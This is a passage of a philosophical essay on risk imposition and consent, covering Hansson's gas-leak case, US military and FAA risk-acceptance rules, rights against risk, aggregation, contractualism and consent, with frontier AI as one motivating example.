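# Who may accept risk on behalf of people who have not consented to it

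## What does it mean to accept a risk that other people bear?

Risk acceptance is a decision, by someone with the authority to make it, to go ahead with an activity despite a known remaining risk. People accept risks for themselves when they climb a mountain or agree to an operation. But often the people who would be harmed are not the ones who decide. When a company runs a chemical plant beside a town, or a government buries nuclear waste that will stay dangerous for longer than any government has lasted, most of the people in danger never agreed to it. Moral philosophers have long asked who may accept a risk on their behalf, and regulators face the same question in practice. The question has now become pressing for artificial intelligence too, because some of the companies developing it say it could cause a global catastrophe.

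*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes a serious gas leak in the machine room of a chemical factory. Somebody has to decide whether to send in the only competent repairman at hand or let the gas out into the open air. If the repairman goes in, he has a 90 per cent chance of dying in an explosion just after he finishes the work. If the gas is let out, he is in no particular danger, but each of 10,000 people living nearby has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from the fumes.

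Suppose the factory's manager makes the decision from an office in another city. The owners benefit, since either course saves their factory, while the repairman or the neighbours bear the risk. A risk bearer is anyone who would suffer the harm if it happened, whether or not they decide or benefit. The neighbours are also third parties because they take no part in the factory's work and have not agreed to its dangers.

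Hermansson and Hansson built a method of ethical analysis, the three-party model, on these roles of decision-maker, beneficiary and risk bearer. *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* (Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand, 2026) restates the model to apply it to nuclear power. The model consists of seven questions. Three compare the risk bearers with the beneficiaries: how far do the risk bearers also benefit, is the division of risks and benefits fair, and could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair? Three compare the risk bearers with the decision-maker: how far did the risk bearers decide on the risk themselves, do they have all the relevant information, and are there some whom nobody can inform or include in the decision? The remaining question is whether the decision-maker profits from danger to others. If the manager releases the gas, the answers to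 nearly all these questions are unfavourable to the neighbours. They gain little from the factory, nobody has asked them, and there may be no time even to warn them.

One person can hold all three roles, as when the repairman owns the factory, it stands alone in a desert, and he goes in to save his own machines. His chance of dying is still 90 per cent. He may be foolish, and his friends may try to stop him, but nobody has imposed the risk on him, and there is little reason to ask most of the seven questions. Hansson remarks that it makes a moral difference whether someone risks his own life or another person's to earn a fortune.

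In most real cases, the person who decides to take a risk bears some of it and other people bear the rest. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson 2018) calls the roles of deciding on a risk, benefiting from it and being exposed to it "distinct but compatible", and includes a separate step to look for ethically problematic combinations of them. A manager who decides and profits while others bear the danger is an obvious candidate. A less obvious one is a manager who lives next to the factory with her children. She shares the danger, which is some evidence that she takes it seriously, but she has agreed only to her own share of it, not to her neighbours'. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes between risks that a person takes voluntarily, risks that others impose on someone who accepts them, and risks that others impose on someone who does not. A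 repairman who willingly does a dangerous job on the manager's orders belongs to the second group.

### Measuring the danger

Regulators and risk analysts measure the size of a risk in several ways, and the results can conflict for the same event. Individual risk is the yearly chance that an activity kills one given person. Societal risk is the yearly chance that one event kills at least a given number of people. Expected deaths are the average number of deaths that would result if the same situation recurred many times. The gas leak is a single emergency, so its figures are chances per leak. If such a leak happened once a century on average, and managers always released the gas, a neighbour's individual risk would be 1 in 100,000 a year.

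Sending in the repairman would cause 0.9 expected deaths (one man with a 0.9 chance of dying), while releasing the gas would cause 10 (10,000 people, each with a 0.001 chance). Anyone who wants to minimise expected deaths must therefore send him in. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse, because it would be unfair to expose one man to a risk of death 900 times that of any neighbour.

Societal risk depends on whether the neighbours would die together, which the example leaves open. Perhaps the gas kills only people with a rare lung weakness, and each neighbour's chance of dying is independent of the rest. Then about ten people will almost certainly die. Or perhaps the wind carries the gas away 999 times in 1,000 and nobody dies, but once in 1,000 the gas kills all 10,000. Each neighbour's chance of dying and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases, but the chance of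 a hundred or more deaths is practically nil in the first and 1 in 1,000 in the second. Hansson claims that sending in the repairman is a fairly safe way to keep down the number of people who actually die. He is right in the first case, but in the second, releasing the gas almost always kills nobody, while sending the repairman in kills him nine times out of ten.

A single figure for expected deaths can hide a possible disaster, and minimising that figure can rule out any extra caution about disasters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, so anyone who strictly minimises expected deaths has to choose the risk of fifty deaths. Many reasonable people would choose the other risk.

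### Who signs: the US military standard

The US military has an unusually explicit procedure for accepting risk, set out in the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). Engineers know this standard as MIL-STD-882E and apply it to weapons, vehicles and software from design to disposal. The current edition, the US Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), makes the first changes to the 2012 text.

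Engineers first list a system's hazards. Under the 2012 text, they then sort each possible mishap into one of four severity categories. Catastrophic means at least one death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. Critical covers permanent partial disability, injuries that could put three or more people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. Marginal mishaps cause someone to miss at least a day of work, and Negligible ones do not. Engineers then assign a probability level of Frequent, Probable, Occasional, Remote or Improbable, the last of which generally means a chance of less than one in a million. They use a matrix to convert each pair of severity and probability into a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low.

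A brake fault that could kill a driver is Catastrophic in severity. If it is likely to occur at some time in the life of a vehicle, its probability is Occasional and the risk is High. A redesign that makes the fault Remote lowers the risk to Serious, and one that makes it Improbable lowers the risk to Medium, the lowest rating possible unless the hazard is eliminated. The engineers must first try to eliminate the hazard. If they cannot, they must reduce the risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow. Someone must then accept the remaining risk before the program exposes anyone to it, and *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), a Department of Defense instruction on engineering, specifies who.

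| Risk level | A possible death falls here if it is | Who accepts the risk | Must the users' representative concur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Occasional, Probable or Frequent | The component acquisition executive (the head of acquisition in an armed service) or the Defense Acquisition Executive | Yes |
| Serious | Remote | An official at the level of program executive officer | Yes |
| Medium | Improbable | The program manager | No |
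| Low | (a possible death is never Low) | The program manager | No |

A missing signature has real consequences. The US Air Force (2015) explained in a set of slides that if engineers find a new High risk in aircraft already in service, the fleet stays on the ground until the component acquisition executive accepts it. (The US Air Force (2026) has lately changed the titles of some of its acquisition executives.)

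The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". Any level of risk in the matrix can be accepted, though higher levels require a more senior official. Once the right official accepts a risk, it counts as acceptable, even if the decision was unwise. The top category of the severity scale, Catastrophic, begins at one death, so it covers both a fault that could kill one pilot and a fault that could kill a whole town. At the same probability, both go to the same official unless the Department has approved a matrix tailored to the program. The scheme therefore does not account for societal risk.

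The people who will use the equipment have a user representative, who takes part throughout the life of the system and must formally concur before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. For a test, the representative is the command or agency responsible for the personnel, equipment and environment at risk. The representative must also be a peer in rank of the official who accepts the risk. This matters because a subordinate would find it hard to refuse. The arrangement still falls short of consent, because a command concurs on behalf of its soldiers and none of them has to sign anything.

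Outsiders have less say than users. Engineers must consider effects on the public when they identify hazards, but no representative of the public has to concur when an official accepts the risk. The nearest equivalent is the National Environmental Policy Act, under which federal agencies study the effects of their projects on the environment. The Department of Defense requires programs to keep a schedule for complying with it. This can give outsiders information and sometimes a chance to comment, but it does not let them withhold agreement. A defender of the system would answer that civilians do have a representative, since the officials who sign serve an elected government. This may be a good answer, but it rests on public authorisation, meaning permission that a population gives through a procedure its members have reason to accept as binding, which is different from the concurrence that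 users get.

### Passengers and bystanders

American rules for commercial spaceflight treat two groups of people differently on the same launch. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses these flights, and Part 460 of its regulations requires the company to tell each passenger in writing that the flight could kill them and that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe for carrying people. The passenger must then consent in writing. Part 460 sets no numerical limit on how dangerous the flight may be for a passenger who has consented.

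People on the ground do not sign anything, but Part 450 limits the risk they may be exposed to. The expected number of casualties (serious injuries or deaths) among the public may not exceed 1 in 10,000 per launch, and no individual member of the public may face more than a 1 in a million chance of becoming a casualty. Workers at neighbouring launch operations, who are neither passengers nor ordinary bystanders, have a looser individual limit of 1 in 100,000. These limits apply per launch, not per year, so someone who lived at the most exposed permitted spot near a site with a hundred launches a year could face a yearly chance of about 1 in 10,000.

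The FAA lets passengers decide for themselves because the company can ask them, and it caps the danger to bystanders because nobody can ask them all. Regulators of industrial plants also use numerical limits. But keeping a risk small does not mean that the people exposed to it have agreed to it. Somebody chose the limit, and the most a bystander could do was send in a comment while the FAA was drafting the rule. Hansson reports that the most common proposals for a risk of death low enough that it need not concern anyone are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. He cautions that people do accept risks at these levels, but that this does not settle whether the risks are acceptable.

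### A good decision by the wrong person

In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, each inhabitant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying within the year from a leak in a tank of poisonous gas at the edge of town. A retired chemist who lives down the road calculates that burning off the gas on a night when the wind blows out to sea would reduce each person's risk to 1 in 100,000, and expected deaths from 10 to 0.1. He has checked his figures, and they are correct. On one such night, without having told anyone, he climbs the fence and burns off the gas.

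The result is hard to fault, but a neighbour who learns of it may want to know who he was to decide that for her, and he cannot answer her by repeating the arithmetic. His figures bear on justification, the reasons that make an act right or wrong on balance. Her complaint is about legitimacy, the standing of a person or body to make a decision for others, whether or not the decision is good. A decision can also be legitimate but unjustified. If the town's elected council holds hearings, listens to the chemist and votes to leave the tank alone, it has the standing to make that decision, even though the decision is probably a bad one.

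The objection that legitimacy is only one more reason to weigh has some merit. The chemist's lack of authority surely counts against what he did, and enough lives at stake could outweigh it. In an emergency we would probably not raise the question, since anyone may break a window to get people out of a fire. But the chemist had months to go to the council. And even if legitimacy is one reason among others, it needs its own kind of evidence, because we cannot tell from a risk estimate, however good, who is entitled to act on it, or from a person's appointment to office whether the risk is worth taking.

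Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, raises the question on the largest scale. A few companies decide internally whether to build and release these models. They and their investors stand to gain a great deal, but if the warnings of global catastrophe are right, everyone alive bears the risk. Does anyone have the standing to accept such a risk for everyone, and if nobody does, may the companies go ahead?

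## Is it wrong to put people at risk without their agreement?

People need standing to accept a risk for others only if exposing others to that risk could wrong them. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, describes a case where exposing someone to a risk seems to wrong her. A woman is asleep when her housemate comes in, points a revolver at her with a bullet in one of its chambers, and pulls the trigger. The gun does not fire, and the housemate never does this again. Suppose that the woman never finds out. Philosophers call this pure risk imposition, because she is neither injured nor frightened. Yet almost everyone thinks the housemate has done something terrible to her.

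Smith (2024) points out in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* that the act has the usual marks of a violated right. The housemate's enjoyment, however great, could not justify it. Anyone there could have used force to stop her, and the state could fairly punish her. The obvious explanation is that people have a right not to be exposed to a risk of harm, in addition to their right not to be harmed. Robert Nozick discussed the problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), and David McCarthy defended the right in 1997. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose work much of this debate draws on, saw the appeal of the idea but, as Bowen notes, did not accept it.

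It is hard to say what the sleeper lost. Claire Finkelstein thinks that risk is itself a harm because it frustrates a person's desire to be safe. John Oberdiek thinks that it diminishes a person's autonomy. Stephen Perry, whose reasons Steigleder (2012) summarises in *Risk and Rights*, denies that risk is a harm at all. Suppose a certain dose of poison in factory air makes a quarter of adult men seriously ill. Perry holds that some workers have a constitution that will make them ill and the others do not. On his view, the 25 per cent figure reflects our ignorance of which are which, and is not a separate burden on each worker. He still believes that exposing someone to a risk can infringe a right, since a person who has an interest in not suffering harm also has an interest in that interest being secure. Bowen also concludes that risk is rarely or never harmful, but does not infer that the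 housemate did nothing wrong.

In discussing pandemic lockdowns, Ryan Doody sets out the argument that if citizens have a right not to be put at significant risk of grievous harm, the state may use coercion to stop others from imposing that risk. On this argument, a person who goes out during an epidemic has no claim to be left alone by the state.

### The problem of paralysis

A right against every risk of harm, taken literally, would forbid nearly everything. It would forbid driving, because the brakes may fail, and making toast, because the toaster may start a fire that kills a neighbour. The chance of such a fire is perhaps one in billions, and the neighbour surely has no right to demand that people not make toast. In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Holm (2016) thinks that this objection looks fatal to the right unless someone can explain what level of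 risk matters morally.

A natural fix is to say that we have a right only against risks above some threshold, such as 1 in 500,000, but this seems to exclude some risks that the right should cover. The risk from ordinary roulette with a six-chambered revolver is far above that threshold, and the risk from making toast is far below it. But suppose the player first picks his revolver at random from a hundred thousand, only one of which has a bullet in one chamber. The sleeper's chance of dying is now 1 in 600,000, so on this view he does not infringe her right. Smith finds this unbelievable, and he seems right, because the player's enjoyment is no better an excuse than before and a bystander would still be justified in knocking the gun out of his hand.

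A threshold also gives people a reason to spread risk more widely. In McCarthy's example, a man wants to secretly dump a toxic chemical. If he tips it into the pond he shares with one neighbour, she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposure to a harmful amount. If he tips it into the river, each of a million people downstream has a 1 in a million chance. If the threshold lies between those two figures, he infringes the neighbour's right by using the pond but nobody's by using the river, so other things being equal he should choose the river. Yet if the risks are independent, using the river creates about a 63 per cent chance that at least one person will be exposed to a harmful amount.

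McCarthy rejected the threshold. He argued that every risk, however slight, infringes a right, but that rights are not absolute. If someone falls suddenly ill and will die without a drug that his neighbour owns, he may take it without asking, even though he infringes her right. Philosophers who follow Thomson call this an infringement and reserve "violation" for infringements without sufficient justification. McCarthy can therefore say that the toast-maker infringes his neighbours' rights but acts permissibly. He can also explain why the river is worse than the pond, since it involves a million infringements instead of one.

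But if a wish for toast can outweigh someone's right, that right seems to count for little. McCarthy also has to explain why making toast is permissible and playing roulette with a hundred thousand revolvers is not, given that both infringe a right. His answer is that the roulette player intends to impose a risk, while the toast-maker merely foresees one. Smith replies with the case of a man whose toaster is broken. A stranger offers him a slice of toast if he will play the low-risk game on his neighbour, and he agrees. He wants only his breakfast, not to endanger anybody, but he behaves hardly better than someone who plays for the thrill. Intentions may well affect what we think of a person, but they do not seem to explain why making toast is permissible and playing the game is not.

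### Paying for the risk

Another way to give the right some weight is to require compensation from anyone who infringes it. For Nozick, full compensation leaves the person no worse off than she would have been without the act. A company could then go ahead with a dangerous activity as long as it fully compensated others for what it did to them.

For small risks the proposal is awkward to carry out. If we priced a death at $10 million, a one in a billion chance of causing it would be worth one cent, and the toast-maker would owe each neighbour a cent every morning. It would be more practical for him to promise to pay only if his toaster burned down the house next door, which is roughly how insurance works. But he may not have the money, and Holm judges that the duty to compensate, like the threshold, has serious practical problems.

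Paying compensation does not justify every risk either. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, imagines a rule that lets people aim a six-chambered gun with five rounds in it at a stranger's legs and pull the trigger once, provided they pay in full for any injury. The rule would be outrageous even if the money made up for the wound. And no amount of money can make up for some injuries. Death is the clearest example, because no payment can make the dead person as well off as she would have been, though money can help her family.

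### What would need explaining

Smith's own repair starts from the idea that "high risk" has two meanings. One is high probability. The other depends on how much explanation the harm would need if it happened. Someone has to win a lottery, so the result needs no special explanation, whichever numbers come up. Likewise, the bullet has to be in some chamber, so a death would need no special explanation once the player had fired, however many revolvers were on the table. But if a man's toast kills his neighbour, we want to know how the wiring failed, why the fire spread and why he did not raise the alarm.

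Smith makes this precise by ranking possible situations by how normal they are, with the most normal at rank zero, the next at rank one, and so on. To find how abnormal a harm would be, given an act, we take the rank of the most normal situations in which the act causes the harm and subtract the rank of the most normal situations in which someone performs the act. The result is zero for roulette, whatever the number of revolvers, and high for toast. Smith proposes that each of us has a right that others not act in ways that would make harm to us insufficiently abnormal. Nozick had hinted at something superficially similar when he suggested that mining and driving differ from roulette because they have social value and are a normal part of life, but Smith does not mean normal in the sense of customary. If a society made roulette a tradition, shooting at people would be no more acceptable.

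The proposal also gives a neat answer about the river. If it would be normal for somebody downstream to suffer harm, then in some normal situation a particular person does, and that person is at high risk in Smith's sense. So a polluter can't make the risk low by spreading it over a million people, but he can by fencing off the river, because a victim would then have had to climb the fence, which would need explaining. Smith accepts that the probabilities might not change, with a 63 per cent chance that someone climbs over and falls ill, and that the river could still be the better choice. He grants that some readers will resist this, and suggests that they look beyond individual rights for their reason.

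Smith's account of risk matters a good deal for dangerous technology. A well-designed chemical plant explodes only after a valve sticks, an alarm fails and an operator misreads a gauge. Each of these failures needs explaining, so the neighbours are at low risk in Smith's sense, even if there are thousands of such plants and one somewhere explodes most years. It is hard to believe that this frequency makes no difference to what the owners may do. Smith allows that people may also have a right against a high probability of harm, in addition to the right he proposes. That would help people who live next to a plant that is likely to explode, but it would bring back the problem of the river for everyone else.

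### A fair exchange of risks

The repairs so far are attempts to identify risks that do not count. Sven Ove Hansson, who devised the case of the gas leak and the repairman, instead includes every risk. He starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. A system of risk-taking can override this right if it is equitable and works to the advantage of the person exposed.

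You and I endanger each other when we drive down each other's streets. Each of us would lose more by giving up the car than we would gain in safety if the other stayed at home, so it is reasonable for us to exchange the risks. Making toast is acceptable for the same reason, because the neighbour also has a toaster or something equally likely to catch fire. Playing Russian roulette on a sleeping housemate is not acceptable, because she gains nothing from a practice in which housemates fire revolvers at each other. The practice must be to her own advantage, and the sum of everybody's advantages would not be enough to override her right not to be put at risk.

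Steigleder holds that people have a right not to be exposed to serious risk without sufficient reason, but also a limited right to act in ways that put others at risk. He argues that forbidding small everyday risks would take away too much of people's freedom, and that permitting graver ones would take away too much of their well-being. This gives him a reason to draw a line between permissible and impermissible risks, but he still has to say where it falls.

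Hansson's exchange looks weakest where some people bear a risk without imposing one in return. People who never drive are still exposed to traffic, and a family downwind of a smelter may get neither wages nor cheap metal from it. Hansson can reply, I think correctly, that such people have a real complaint, and that the smelter's owner should either give the family a share of the benefit or stop. It is less clear who decides that an exchange is equitable. The two drivers never agreed to theirs, and someone who thinks it a bad bargain is still exposed to the traffic. She could waive her right by consenting, but the exchange is supposed to justify the risk when she has not consented.

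### Adding up gains and losses

The aggregate view offers a simpler rule than these repairs, which is to accept a risk when its total expected benefit exceeds its total expected harm. Professional risk analysts already work in much this way. Hansson observes that they often use "risk" to mean the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by a measure of how bad it would be. On the aggregate view, we add up these numbers for everyone affected, weigh them against the benefits, and choose the act with the best balance. This allows everyday acts like making toast, because toast is worth far more than a billionth of a death. The river is worse than the pond because it causes a thousand times as much expected harm, with one expected victim rather than a thousandth of one.

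Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, makes perhaps the best case for aggregation, which means adding up gains and losses across people. She argues that philosophers who reject it mostly test their principles on unusual cases, but nearly all the harm people cause unintentionally comes from ordinary conduct that carries some risk. In her view, principles that avoid aggregation would forbid all such conduct, and those that permit some of it turn out to aggregate after all. For example, a lower speed limit would save some lives but make many people's journeys longer. A legislator who picks any limit above walking pace has traded lives for time, and if she denies weighing the numbers, we can fairly ask how else she chose.

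The objection is that the sum does not reflect who gains and who loses. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) retells a famous example by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. An accident in a television transmitter room leaves a worker called Jones suffering extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to free him is to interrupt the signal for about fifteen minutes, while millions of people are watching a World Cup match. Each viewer would be only slightly annoyed, but if we may add their annoyances together, enough of them will outweigh Jones's pain, and the broadcast should go on. Almost nobody accepts this conclusion. Someone who adds up harms can give more weight to severe pain, but as long as that weight is finite, a large enough audience will outweigh it.

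Roulette with many revolvers raises the same problem for adding up harms and benefits. With enough guns, the expected harm to the sleeper falls below that of making toast, and Smith points out that the total could then favour playing the game. More seriously, a government that reasons this way may put its most dangerous factories beside the same few thousand poor families every time, provided that everyone else gains enough. Those families could fairly object that they have been shown only that others benefit, not why they should accept the risk themselves. The aggregator replies that refusing to add also has victims. When an engineer makes the factory safer for its few neighbours at enormous cost, the money might have saved more people elsewhere, and they too could ask why nobody considered them.

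### Justifying a risk to each person

Scanlon's contractualism makes those families' demand the test of right and wrong. An act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would disallow it. A person can reject a principle only for her own reasons, such as what it would do to her body, freedom or status, and not on behalf of a group or the general welfare. It is also unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. So we compare the strongest individual complaint against each principle. Jones's complaint about being left in pain is stronger than any single viewer's complaint about missing fifteen minutes of football, so contractualism requires helping him however many viewers there are. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, emphasises that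 comparing individuals' reasons in this way replaces adding them up across people.

Scanlon's test is clear enough when we know who will suffer what. With risk we don't know this, and James Lenman and Johann Frick are among the philosophers who have tried to extend the test to such cases. The main division is between ex ante contractualists, who consider the objections each person could raise beforehand, given her prospects, and ex post contractualists, who consider the objections people will be able to raise afterwards, given the harm that somebody can be expected to suffer.

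Endörfer uses air travel to show that ex ante and ex post contractualism can reach opposite verdicts. Suppose ten million people who never fly live under flight paths, and each has a one in a million chance over a lifetime of being severely injured by falling debris. Beforehand, each can complain only of that small chance, which is a lesser burden than giving up air travel altogether, so the ex ante contractualist allows flying. But about ten people will lose an arm or suffer something comparable. Whoever they turn out to be, each will have a much stronger complaint than a traveller who has to take the train, so the ex post contractualist forbids flying, at least until something is done for the victims.

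This sounds far too strict, and a case from Frick makes it sound worse. A virus will kill a million children unless the state vaccinates them. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and leaves the survivors unharmed. A parent choosing for one child could reasonably pick the second vaccine, and Frick argues that a government which gives it to all of them is only doing the same thing a million times. But about a thousand children will die, and an ex post contractualist, who compares one child's death with another's paralysed leg, has to choose the first vaccine, even though the second was in every child's interests beforehand. Holm (2018), in *The Luckless and the Doomed*, disputes Frick's argument but concludes only that the ex post version remains a live option.

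The ex ante version also has implications that are hard to accept. In a case that Steuwer takes from Michael Otsuka, a government can avert a disaster either by an action that will make a man called Bob Johnson lose a leg, or by releasing a dust cloud over California. The dust will kill exactly one of forty million Californians, the one with a certain genetic predisposition, and no one knows who that is. Bob is certain to lose his leg, while each Californian, as far as anyone can tell, has a 1 in 40 million chance of dying, which is no worse than many everyday risks. So it seems that the ex ante contractualist must save the leg and kill the Californian, merely because nobody can identify the victim. Steuwer answers that someone already has the predisposition, and that this person's risk is 100 per cent whether or not we can identify them. He accepts that if a truly random device were to pick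 the victim, no particular person would yet be certain to die, and the government could release the dust. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, thinks contractualists will find the implications of judging ex ante so hard to accept that they should judge ex post.

Endörfer's own objection is about compensation for the injured. Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under the flight path, loses his left arm when debris hits him in his field. Suppose that $500,000 would fully make up for the arm. The airlines could promise that sum to anyone injured by debris, or they could give everyone under the flight paths 50 cents now ($500,000 multiplied by the one-in-a-million chance of injury) and nothing later. Both schemes have an expected cost of $5 million, and beforehand they are worth the same to anyone who is neutral about risk. If the airlines raised the upfront payment to a dollar, Jeb would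 have reason to prefer that scheme. Endörfer thinks it callous to tell a man who has lost his arm that he has already had his dollar, and he argues that someone who judges only by prospects cannot explain why this is callous.

Ex ante contractualists can appeal to a separate duty to help people in trouble, but Endörfer argues that this doesn't save their view. If the duty is generous enough to make up for Jeb's arm, then ex post contractualists can allow flying too, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage, that it forbids less. If the duty extends only to stopping the bleeding and driving him to hospital, the ex ante view is still callous. Ex ante contractualists can also say that most people are not neutral about risk and would rather have the insurance. Endörfer replies that a large enough payment in advance, perhaps $10,000, would win most of them over. This reply seems weaker to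 me, since the scheme would then cost $100 billion instead of $5 million. He answers that contractualists may not add up the small costs to each person who pays, but that only shows how large a total expense this rule can require.

Compensation therefore makes the ex post version much less strict, but it does nothing for people who are killed. Endörfer concludes that planes should not fly over Jeb if debris would kill him and nobody would suffer anything comparable without air travel. When lives are at stake on both sides, he would break the tie by counting them, so an ambulance may speed through traffic if it can be expected to save two people for each one it kills.

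### The same risk twice

The theories disagree about the distinction, raised earlier by the gas leak, between scattered deaths and a single disaster when the risk to each person is the same. Suppose a new factory brings somewhat cheaper heating to everyone in a city of a million people, but exposes each of them to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. In one version, the factory gives off a faint vapour that affects each person independently, and about a hundred people will die. In the other, the factory is clean but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploding and killing everyone in the city.

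| | Independent deaths | One shared event |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of dying | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected deaths | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that somebody dies | Practically certain | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that a thousand or more die | Practically nil | 1 in 10,000 |

As with the gas, expected deaths are the same in both cases. A probability threshold does not distinguish them either, and McCarthy would find a million infringements in both. On Hansson's account of exchange, if the cheaper heating is a fair return in one case, it is fair in the other, because the risk and the return are the same. Under ex ante contractualism, each inhabitant has the same complaint in both cases, which is death discounted by its probability of one in ten thousand. Smith might distinguish them, but only by the mechanism. He would count the vapour as the graver imposition if it kills by something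 like a lottery and the explosion would need a long chain of unusual failures. If the mechanisms were swapped, he would count the explosion as graver.

Only ex post contractualism distinguishes the two cases solely by how the risks are correlated. Endörfer gives the future victim an undiscounted complaint only when it is nearly certain that there will be a victim. The vapour is nearly certain to kill someone, so a complaint of death outweighs slightly cheaper heating, and the factory must close. The explosion has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing anybody, so nobody has an undiscounted complaint, and the factory may well be allowed to stay open. Perhaps surprisingly, the theory is therefore stricter about the factory that will kill about a hundred people than about the one that might kill a million.

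The difference between the two city cases does not depend on drawing a sharp line at near certainty. Steuwer objects to such lines. If a coin toss is sure to harm one of two people, it would be strange for the morality of tossing it to change because we remember that it might land on its edge. He describes an alternative for ex post contractualists, who could rank people in every possible outcome from the worst off to the best off, then discount the complaint at each rank by the chance that the person there escapes harm. With the vapour, the worst-off person is practically certain to die, the hundredth has about an even chance of dying, and the two-hundredth has almost none. With the explosion, the chance is 1 in 10,000 at all million ranks. The vapour is therefore much worse if we compare the strongest single complaints. If we add up the complaints at every rank, both cases come to a hundred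 deaths, and we are back with the aggregate view. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting the risks that people live under as well as the harms they finally suffer. That would not reverse the ranking here, since everyone lives under the same risk in both cases.

There is some reason to prefer the explosion. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000 nobody dies, whereas the vapour kills a hundred people for the sake of cheaper heating. The explosion is also fairer in one respect, because the inhabitants all live or all die, so nobody is sacrificed for the comfort of the rest. But many people would be more afraid of losing the whole city, and they are not obviously confused. The explosion would also destroy the city's families, its language or religion, and whatever its people were building together. An aggregator can include these further losses and rank the explosion lower,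 but is then no longer just counting deaths. Contractualists will find these losses harder to include, since it is not easy to say whose personal complaint they would be.

A global catastrophe is a shared event of this kind that threatens everyone. Two things change with the scale. The first is the size of the individual risk. If an undertaking has a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone alive, each person's complaint is about as serious as if someone had fired at her with a ten-chambered revolver holding one bullet. Contractualists of either kind can condemn that without adding up complaints, unless the alternative would be nearly as bad for somebody. Small chances cause difficulty. At 1 in 100,000, each person's complaint is slight, perhaps weaker than her complaint against losing a useful technology, so an ex ante contractualist may let the undertaking proceed. But with eight billion people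 at risk, the expected number of deaths is 80,000. An aggregator would require a very large benefit, and a still larger one if the loss of all later generations also counts.

The other change is that nobody can be compensated. After the vapour, the factory's owners can support the families of the dead, and even after the explosion, the victims' relatives in other cities can go to court. If a catastrophe kills everyone, nobody is left to pay or be paid. Insurance, which did most to soften ex post contractualism, could not pay out either, and owners would lose the selfish reason to take care that fear of liability ordinarily gives them.

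Any compensation for such a risk must therefore come beforehand. It might be money or the expected benefits of the undertaking itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has based a calculation in favour of building advanced AI on such benefits. Endörfer thought advance compensation callous in Jeb's case, where the airlines could have waited and paid him properly. With a global catastrophe, no better arrangement is available, so the charge has less force. But advance compensation must also be worth the risk to each person who receives it, including those who would get little from the undertaking, and some of them would refuse it.

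## Can a whole population give consent?

Some people would refuse any payment for a risk that everyone shares. Whether their refusal should count depends partly on what consent requires, and medicine has the most developed account of that. Suppose a surgeon proposes an operation that has a 1 in 100 chance of killing the patient. For her consent to be valid, the surgeon must tell her the risks and the alternatives, and she must understand them. She must also be free to refuse without losing the rest of her care, and to change her mind after agreeing. A volunteer in a medical trial can likewise leave at any stage without penalty.

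According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the requirement of informed consent gives one non-expert a veto, even against the will of many expert physicians. A large benefit to other people does not override that veto. Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, observes that researchers may not justify performing a painful and disabling experiment that nobody would agree to by appealing to its value.

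Even valid consent may not make every risk permissible. Samuel Scheffler asked in 1985 what consent can legitimate, and Segal and Wendler (2024) return to the question for medical trials in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*. Regulations around the world set no maximum risk for consenting adults, yet most review committees regard some trials as too dangerous. A common explanation is that such trials could damage public trust in research. Segal and Wendler object that this makes the wrong depend on whether the public finds out, and they defend a limit that does not depend on such outside factors. If they are right, even unanimous agreement might not make a sufficiently dangerous project permissible.

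### Consent that nobody asks for

*Consenting to Geoengineering* (Wong, 2015) assesses whether explicit, implied or hypothetical consent could apply to geoengineering, which means deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. A patient who agrees to surgery gives explicit consent. Implied and hypothetical consent are tempting for large projects because they don't require asking anyone. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks geoengineering is perhaps the closest analogy in the literature to the release of superhuman AI, because both could affect virtually everyone.

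Implied or tacit consent is consent that we infer from what someone does. A patient who rolls up her sleeve when the nurse brings out a needle has agreed to a blood test without saying a word. She knows what the nurse is about to do, and she could pull her arm away. Some political philosophers have claimed that citizens similarly accept a government's authority by continuing to live under it. David Hume replied that a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep does not consent to the captain's authority by staying, since he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

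People who live beside a chemical plant can refuse the risk more easily than Hume's passenger could, but they would have to sell their houses, perhaps at a loss, and many may not know what is in the tanks. People who are said to consent tacitly in this way usually have no affordable way to refuse, and often lack information too. With particles in the upper atmosphere, nobody could refuse the risk, however much they were able to pay.

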